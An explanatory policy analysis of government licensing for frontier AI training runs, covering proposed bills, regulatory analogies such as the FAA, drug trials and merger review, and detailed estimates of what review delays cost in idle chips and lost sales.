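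The second step is probably the most valuable, because a regulator can inspect a data centre and its access controls without relying on a forecast.

The weak point is the timing of the third step. The regulator would write the requirements for release while the developer was already spending money on the run. It would be better to agree beforehand on at least some results that would stop a release. Twenty-nine days is also very little time to write a complete list of requirements for a new kind of model. Waiting could help, because the checkpoints may reveal skills that nobody thought to ask about, but the regulator could add requirements for those skills to an earlier list.

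*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record to support using the agency as a model, counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That count predates the collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. It also leaves out the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346. The FAA had certified the MAX after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work. An AI regulator with few experts would be under strong pressure to rely on developers' employees in the same way.

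Aircraft certification is also slow. Castro says the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, by which time a frontier model would be long obsolete. *Certified Safe* proposes saving some time by preparing for the release review during training. It lists keeping the regulatory burden low enough not to hold back American innovation as an unsolved problem.

### Belfield's gradual path

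A government could start with a weaker requirement than a licence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a path in which developers at first only have to notify the government of a large run. As models become more dangerous, regulators start to require a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a project is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to make one. An outside assessor could comment on the safety case.

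The regulator could eventually require its own approval for a run, and the developer would have to show that the risks were low enough before going ahead. Belfield compares this with the permission regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Rocket launches are the weaker comparison because engineers know a great deal about how rockets fail and can work out where debris would fall and how many people live there. Nobody can make a similar calculation for an AI model. A regulator can also do little once a rocket has launched, whereas a developer can stop a training run on any day. Permission to start is therefore less important for a training run, as long as somebody is watching it.

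High-risk biology is a much closer analogy to AI training. A scientist who alters a virus may not know how dangerous the result will be, and often runs the experiment to find out. Reviewers can still check the laboratory's containment, the staff's training and the plan for an accident. An AI regulator could likewise check the security of the cluster, the isolation of the test systems and the developer's plan for a model that turns out more capable than expected.

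Belfield argues that approval would add little work, because a frontier run is already expensive and developers plan and check it carefully. This is a good argument about paperwork, but it doesn't address delays or mistaken refusals, which are likely to do much more harm. He also assumed that only a few companies would each do one or two such runs a year. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which both ControlAI and the Sanders and Casar bill use, would cover far more runs than that, since a run of that size costs only about $10 million to $21 million at the example's rental prices.

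The gradual approach would let officials gain experience before they had the power to refuse permission. After reading 20 notices and seeing how the models turned out, they would know much more about which facts in a plan are informative. The risk is that the government would still be collecting notices when it needed to require licences. Belfield ties each step to rising risks but doesn't name a test result or incident that would trigger the next one, so a legislature using this plan would have to choose the triggers itself.

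### Judging a model that does not exist

Critics object that officials can't tell whether a model will be dangerous before a developer has trained it. The forecasting evidence largely supports them.

Supporters can reply that a licence need not depend on a forecast about the model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator could have refused every frontier run that year on security grounds alone.

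This reply is convincing for conditions on how the developer conducts the run, but it also limits what the licence can do. If a developer with good security and monitoring applies to train a model that might be very dangerous, the regulator still has to forecast how dangerous the model will be. It could set limits on the run and require tests at checkpoints, but it would rarely have strong enough evidence to refuse a licence.

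*Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments and of a complete set of safety requirements among the main obstacles. It urges agencies and companies to work on better tests before anyone needs the licence.

### Incumbents and foreign rivals

Licences can protect the companies that already have them. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. According to *Certified Safe*, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who publicly supported requiring approval in 2023, which is also a little suspicious.

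Supporters of licensing usually reply that a high threshold would spare small companies, since only firms that can spend over $100 million on a run would need a licence, and they can afford the legal costs. This argument is less persuasive at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and ControlAI's 100-chip threshold for data centres could affect universities and start-ups.

A high threshold doesn't solve the problem of delay, however. While waiting for permission, an established developer can use its chips for other work, but a new company that has rented a cluster for its first large model may have no other use for the chips and no income. A fixed deadline for decisions would therefore help new companies more than established ones.

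In opposing review before release, Castro argues that other countries will keep building frontier models and that Americans will be able to download many of them. This objection about foreign rivals applies at least as well to review before training, since refusing permission for a training run in California would not stop one in Beijing. President Trump made a blunter version of the argument at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as Roll Call reported.

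Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a fair criticism of self-regulation, but it doesn't answer the question about China. The bill would partly address that question by requiring the new department to pursue agreements with other countries to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would begin before any were signed.

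Belfield proposes using access to advanced chips to secure cooperation. Countries would get the most advanced chips only if an international agency certified their rules on frontier AI, and a government could also withhold them from any company that refused to cooperate. This might work on countries that have to buy their chips from the United States and its allies, but China is developing its own, and the more it succeeds, the less it would lose by staying out.

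The argument about foreign rivals partly supports requiring a licence. If a foreign government can steal a model from a badly secured cluster, an American developer's training run speeds up the rival too. A licence that required good security before training would protect the American lead, even if it delayed the run a little. The argument about rivals is strongest against a general pause, which would hold back developers with good security as well as those without it.

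### Training and use

Castro also compares AI models to software, publishing and speech. Americans don't need permission to publish, and the law punishes fraud or defamation afterwards. He thinks the law should treat AI the same way and hold people responsible for misusing it. Reason makes a related complaint about the Sanders and Casar bill, which appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done.

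This objection holds for most models, but it assumes that a model can do harm only when somebody uses it. The Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's own tests. Punishing the developer afterwards is also a poor remedy for a disaster that costs more than the developer can pay.

The comparison with publishing is the part of Castro's critique that applies least to training, because a developer that trains a model in private hasn't yet published anything. It fits the release of a model's weights better. His preferred alternative, voluntary testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't be used before training either, because there is no new model to test. He also recommends fixing the insecure software that attackers exploit, which would be worth doing whether or not training required a licence.

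### Legal authority

Executive Order 14110 only required companies to report training runs, and a power to forbid them would go much further. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political importance. A veto over the AI industry's largest projects would very likely be such a power, so a president who tried to create a training licence by executive order would probably lose in court.

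Everyone who has proposed a training licence in the United States seems to accept that it should be created by statute. The statute also has to be precise, because since 2024 federal judges have decided for themselves what an unclear law means instead of deferring to the agency. A threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to apply, and Wilkins reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would let the secretary adjust it as technology advances. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is much harder to apply, particularly in a law with prison sentences of up to 20 years. *Reason* points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a researcher could face prosecution for misjudging how much a model would speed up research.

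### After the November elections

Sanders and Casar's bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when they introduced it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

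The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects for AI regulation in general. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced development to top the party's agenda on the first day, but Wilkins writes that it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if both chambers then passed it, President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. S. 2938 and the stalled Senate draft, which do not require permission to train, will also lapse unless Congress acts on them first.

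In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted. Private member's bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*.

Casar now seems to want a smaller bill. In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract some Republicans. Reason found that the larger bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A bill only about recursive self-improvement would need a definition, and a compute threshold couldn't serve as one, because developers can use AI to improve AI in experiments far too small to need a training licence.

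## The cost of waiting while a government reviews a run

A licence to train would make developers wait for an answer. The last premise of the argument for early review is that the benefits of the review outweigh the losses from this wait. The chips may do less valuable work during the review, and the model will arrive later. A developer that keeps every chip busy avoids the first loss, but its model is still delayed.

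### What idle chips cost

In the worst case, all 100,000 chips in the example cluster do nothing while the government decides. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed, that costs:

100,000 × 24 × $3 = $7.2 million a day

A 30-day review would therefore cost $216 million, and a 90-day review $648 million. The 30-day cost is about the same as that of the example run at that price, since the run lasts 29 days and an idle chip rents for as much as a busy one. The developer would save only a little on electricity. If the chips draw as much power as OpenAI's, electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $160,000 a day, or 2% of the rent.

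Rental prices rose sharply in 2026. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists an H100 on a longer contract at $1.45 to $2.00 an hour in December 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. By September the H100 had reached $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026) in the South Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In late November the market rate for the H200, a later version with more memory, was $6.53, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. The two chips have the same peak speed, so 100,000 H200s would take about as long as 100,000 H100s to complete the example run.

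| Price used | Per chip-hour | 100,000 chips idle for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | $3.00 | $216 million |
| H100 on a longer contract, April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $151–194 million |
| H100, September 2026 | $3.28 | $236 million |
| H200, SpaceX's offer for early 2027 | About $5 | $360 million |
| H200, market rate, late November 2026 | $6.53 | $470 million |

So $3 now looks low, though probably not by as much as the last row suggests. Nobody could rent out 100,000 chips at once without pushing the price down. SpaceX was offering a block of 50,000 H200s at 23% below the market rate. The market was also falling, with Ornn's H200 price down 16% since early November.

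These figures already include depreciation, because the owner sets the rent to cover the chip's loss of value, along with power, the building, interest and some profit. Adding depreciation separately would count it twice. Suppose a chip and its share of the other equipment cost $40,000 and last five years. Depreciation is then about $0.91 an hour, and adding it to the $3 hourly rent would inflate the 30-day figure from $216 million to $282 million. A developer that owns its chips can count either the rent it could have charged or its own costs, but not both.

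The rent is also only a stand-in for the real loss, which is the work the chips would otherwise have done. A developer with a long lease owes the rent whether or not the run is delayed. The current market price is a reasonable guess at what the lost work is worth, so a developer that signed at $2 when others are now paying $5 should count $5, provided it could find a tenant at that price.

### Whether the chips would be idle

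Large developers have plenty of other work. If the best alternative is worth a share v of the rent, a 30-day review costs:

Cost = $216 million × (1 − v)

If v is 90%, the cost falls to about $22 million for a 30-day wait, or $65 million for 90 days. If v is 50%, a 30-day wait costs $108 million. The cost depends far more on v than on the rental price, so it matters whether 90% is realistic.

OpenAI and Anthropic already use most of their computing for things other than final runs, which suggests that they could find other work for a cluster while it waits for review. The best evidence that a very large site can switch uses comes from SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while it moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX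 S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers. The capacity was to build up over May and June, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes. So a site more than twice the size of the example cluster was due to change both its user and its purpose in about two months.

SpaceX described the deal as a way to make money from unused capacity. But Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg's account that SpaceX couldn't make the site work for its own models because the network was ageing, the chips came from different generations, and data took too long to reach two other campuses more than ten miles away.

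Both accounts are encouraging about v, because the same chips were still worth renting for another purpose. Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so one slow link or mismatched chip can hold up the rest. Users' requests are mostly independent, so a developer can spread them over almost any working hardware. A cluster good enough to train a frontier model can therefore usually serve users, but a cluster that can serve users often can't train such a model. A developer waiting for permission needs to switch from training to serving, which is the easier direction, though it has to move the users elsewhere when permission arrives.

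Using the chips to serve users is worth 90% of the rent only if users will pay enough, and that has become less certain. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, which developers charge for, fell sharply. Cheaper models with published weights and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic drove token prices down. According to Parekh, rents for one recent Nvidia chip have risen 48% since late August, and Anthropic's token prices have fallen 49%. Use has grown as prices have fallen, so there would be enough demand to keep the chips busy, but the revenue may be much less than the market rent.

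The developer could also sublet the cluster. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* shows that some already do, though it was published just as supply was overtaking demand. SpaceX's block of H200s gives a rough idea of the discount on a large cluster. If the developer sublets at 77% of the market rate, v is 77% and the 30-day cost is about $50 million.

But SpaceX was looking for tenants well in advance, for early 2027, and few companies want 100,000 chips for exactly 30 days. Subletting would help more after a refusal or during a very long review.

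The rental market for chips can change within months. From February to April, SemiAnalysis listed H100s available without a contract as sold out, and *The Great GPU Shortage*, also from SemiAnalysis, compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. A developer waiting for a review that spring could easily have rented out its chips, but it would have struggled to buy back the chip time later.

Experiments are probably the best use of a short wait, because they require no customers and may improve the run under review. They are worth less than the rent if the developer has already done the most useful ones. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, a v of 80–90% over 30 days seems plausible, though nobody has measured it. For a new company with one cluster and one planned model, v could be much closer to zero.

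### Who pays when the chips wait

Under the long contracts described earlier, the developer bears most of the loss. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes how the same arrangement has worked in Anthropic's favour. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had booked in advance. When something such as a review holds back sales, the fixed bill takes up a larger share of revenue than it otherwise would.

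A right to cancel offers little protection over these periods. If Anthropic gave SpaceX the required 90 days' notice on the first day of a 90-day review, it would have to keep paying until the last day of the review.

Shorter leases move some of the risk to the owner. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on the 50,000 H200s, so SpaceX has to find another tenant or lose the rent. If reviews became common, owners would presumably charge more for short leases, and developers would still pay for part of the risk.

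### The cost of a later model

Now suppose that the chips stay fully busy and lose no value at all. The model still arrives a month late.

How much revenue a month's delay costs depends on what happens at the end of the model's life. If the model in the earlier example earns its $600 million evenly over a year, and that year starts a month later, the developer loses about a month's interest, or $5 million at 10% a year. If a rival's model will make it obsolete on a fixed date, the developer loses a month of sales, or $50 million. The loss is larger still if the first month is the most profitable.

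A delay costs the biggest companies more. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $2.7 billion a month. A new model that raised this by a tenth would bring in an extra $270 million a month, more than the rent on the idle example cluster. Some of the revenue Anthropic lost during a delay would be a real loss to the economy, and some would only move to another developer, since a customer who can't buy from Anthropic may buy from OpenAI.

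Developers worry at least as much about their position relative to rivals. At METR's doubling rate of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can do grows by a factor of about 1.2 in a month:

2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21

The best public models are at 27 hours, and the frontier would reach about 33 hours after a month of progress and about 48 after three. A month's delay can be enough to turn a leading model into an ordinary one. But if every American developer faces the same review, they lose ground only to developers abroad and to anyone who evades the rule.

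Delaying every run would also have a different effect from delaying one model. Suppose a developer trains a new generation every six months and each review adds a month. If all progress depended on these runs, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 4.2, and a year's progress would be a factor of about 7 instead of 10. This is an upper limit on the slowdown, because experiments and work on existing models would continue during each review. A government concerned about foreign competition would still worry most about this kind of delay, since the gap would keep growing.

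Users also lose when a review delays a better model by a month, since that model might help a scientist find a drug or a small firm fix its software. The loss is the difference between the new model and the best one already available, which is small for much ordinary work. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that businesses "can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done". People whose problems only the newest models can solve lose the most, and there is no good way to estimate what a month is worth to them. Delay also postpones misuse and gives defenders time to fix software that a better model could attack.

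The $22 million cost of switching the chips to other work and the $50 million of lost sales add up to $72 million. If an accident would do $10 billion of damage, as in the earlier example, a rough estimate is that the review would have to lower the chance of one by 0.72 percentage points on average to cover its cost. If the chips sit idle, the total is $266 million and the review would have to lower the chance by 2.7 points.

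Those are averages over all runs. If only one review in 20 changes anything, that review has to lower the chance of an accident by about 14 percentage points. A review that checks whether the developer has isolated its test systems might do this for a badly planned run, but one that mostly collects forecasts of test scores probably wouldn't. For a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars, the required reduction would be tiny, and the argument would depend on whether the review lowers the risk at all.

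### Review clocks elsewhere

American companies already wait for government review before they merge, start drug trials or manufacture new chemicals. The deadlines for these reviews vary less than the consequences of an agency missing one.

| Review | Deadline | If the agency has not acted by then |
|---|---|---|
| Large merger | 30 days for most deals | The companies can merge |
| First human trial of a new drug | 30 days | The trial can begin |
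| New chemical | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company keeps waiting |
| Environmental assessment | One year | The project keeps waiting, and its sponsor can go to court |
| Environmental impact statement | Two years | The same |

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the antitrust agencies can ask merging companies for more documents before the initial 30-day waiting period ends. The companies must then usually wait until 30 days after supplying them to complete the deal, and the whole process can take most of a year. In recent years the agencies have done this in only about 2% of reported deals, the ones that seemed to need a longer investigation.

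The Food and Drug Administration can stop a drug trial before it begins or at any time afterwards. A drug trial resembles a training run more closely than a merger does, because the agency can still usefully intervene after the start. But its reviewers have more evidence than an AI regulator would. They see results from animal and laboratory studies, and the trial usually begins with low doses in a few people.

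The review of new chemicals is a discouraging example. Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within the review period. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision first. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the agency had typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time, and attributed much of the delay to poor workforce planning. An AI regulator competing with Anthropic and OpenAI for staff could easily have the same trouble, and delays would cost $7.2 million a day.

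Environmental reviews are slower still. The Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, with a median of three and a half. The 2023 law that amended NEPA set the limits in the table. The median had fallen to a little over two years by 2024, but many of those reviews began before the new limits, so the limits probably explain only part of the drop. If an agency misses its deadline, the project isn't automatically approved, but its sponsor can ask a judge to set a new date.

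A review before training could not follow NEPA's two-year timetable. At METR's doubling rate, the length of tasks the best models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time, so the training plan would be obsolete long before the government approved it.

All of these review periods also exclude some of the wait. A company may spend months preparing its filing and talking to officials before the period begins, and agencies can often pause or restart it by requesting information. A 30-day review period for training runs could easily mean a 60-day wait.

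### Filing during the small experiments

A developer can avoid most of the wait by filing early. It spends weeks or months on small experiments before a large run, and a regulator could read the plan in that time. If the regulator answers before the cluster is free, the review causes no idle chips or lost sales.

The difficulty is that the forecasts depend on evidence from the experiments, but the most useful experiments need not come last. A test run with 1/300 of the example run's compute would take about ten days on 1,000 chips. With planning, the developer could finish it well before filing, then send the regulator later results as they came in.

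The developer may also change its plan after filing. If every change restarts the review, developers will stop improving their plans or file vague ones that cover anything. A sensible rule would restart the review only for large changes, such as raising the planned compute by more than 30% (the error that the European Commission already tolerates in estimates) or giving the model tools that the filing did not mention.

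A regulator can also do some of the work once instead of before every run. A data centre's security doesn't change much between runs a few months apart, so if an inspector has already approved it, the regulator can concentrate on the model when reviewing each run.

### Automatic approval and early answers

Automatic approval at a deadline limits the longest wait. It does little to shorten the average wait if officials use all the time they have, so a regulator should also be able to answer before the deadline.

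Copying the two stages of merger review would help more. If every run got a ten-day check and one in ten then got a further 90 days, the average wait would be 19 days, against 90 if every run got the long review. However, a dangerous plan that looks ordinary would pass the ten-day check. Officials could reduce that risk by choosing a few ordinary-looking plans at random for the longer review, though those developers would understandably complain.

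An understaffed agency may approve some plans by default, without reading them. This is worse than only requiring developers to notify the government, because a developer whose plan nobody read can still say that the government approved its run.

### Starting at the developer's own risk

A government could instead let a developer start training at once, on condition that the developer stops and locks the weights away if the government rejects the run. A developer whose run is approved loses no time.

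Most developers would accept. Let r be the chance of refusal. Starting at once risks the $208 million run, so the expected loss is $208 million × r. Waiting costs $22 million in less valuable work, plus $50 million in lost sales if the government approves the run:

208r = 22 + 50(1 − r), so r ≈ 28%

A developer would therefore start training at once unless it thought the chance of refusal was above about 28%. Few developers would apply if they thought refusal was that likely, so in practice the review would happen during training rather than before it.

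If a 30-day review started at the same time as the 29-day example run, the regulator would give its answer the day after pretraining finished. By then the developer would have spent the money and would have a finished base model to argue about. This brings back the sunk-cost problem that early review was supposed to avoid. It may also affect the regulator, since officials who refuse will have to explain why a $208 million model should stay on a locked computer.

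The government could limit how much of the run the developer may complete before it decides. A limit of 10% of the compute would keep spending to about $21 million and give the regulator a checkpoint to test. But the developer would reach the limit in three days and then wait 27 days for the decision, so a limit low enough to prevent the problem also removes most of the benefit of starting early. A ten-day review would work better, because the run would be about a third complete when the decision came.

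Starting a run at the developer's own risk makes most sense when the main worry is a later stage, such as reinforcement learning with tools. The developer could pretrain the model during the review and wait for permission before giving it access to other computers. Starting early makes least sense when the main worry is theft of the weights, because the developer would create them before anyone had checked whether it could protect them.
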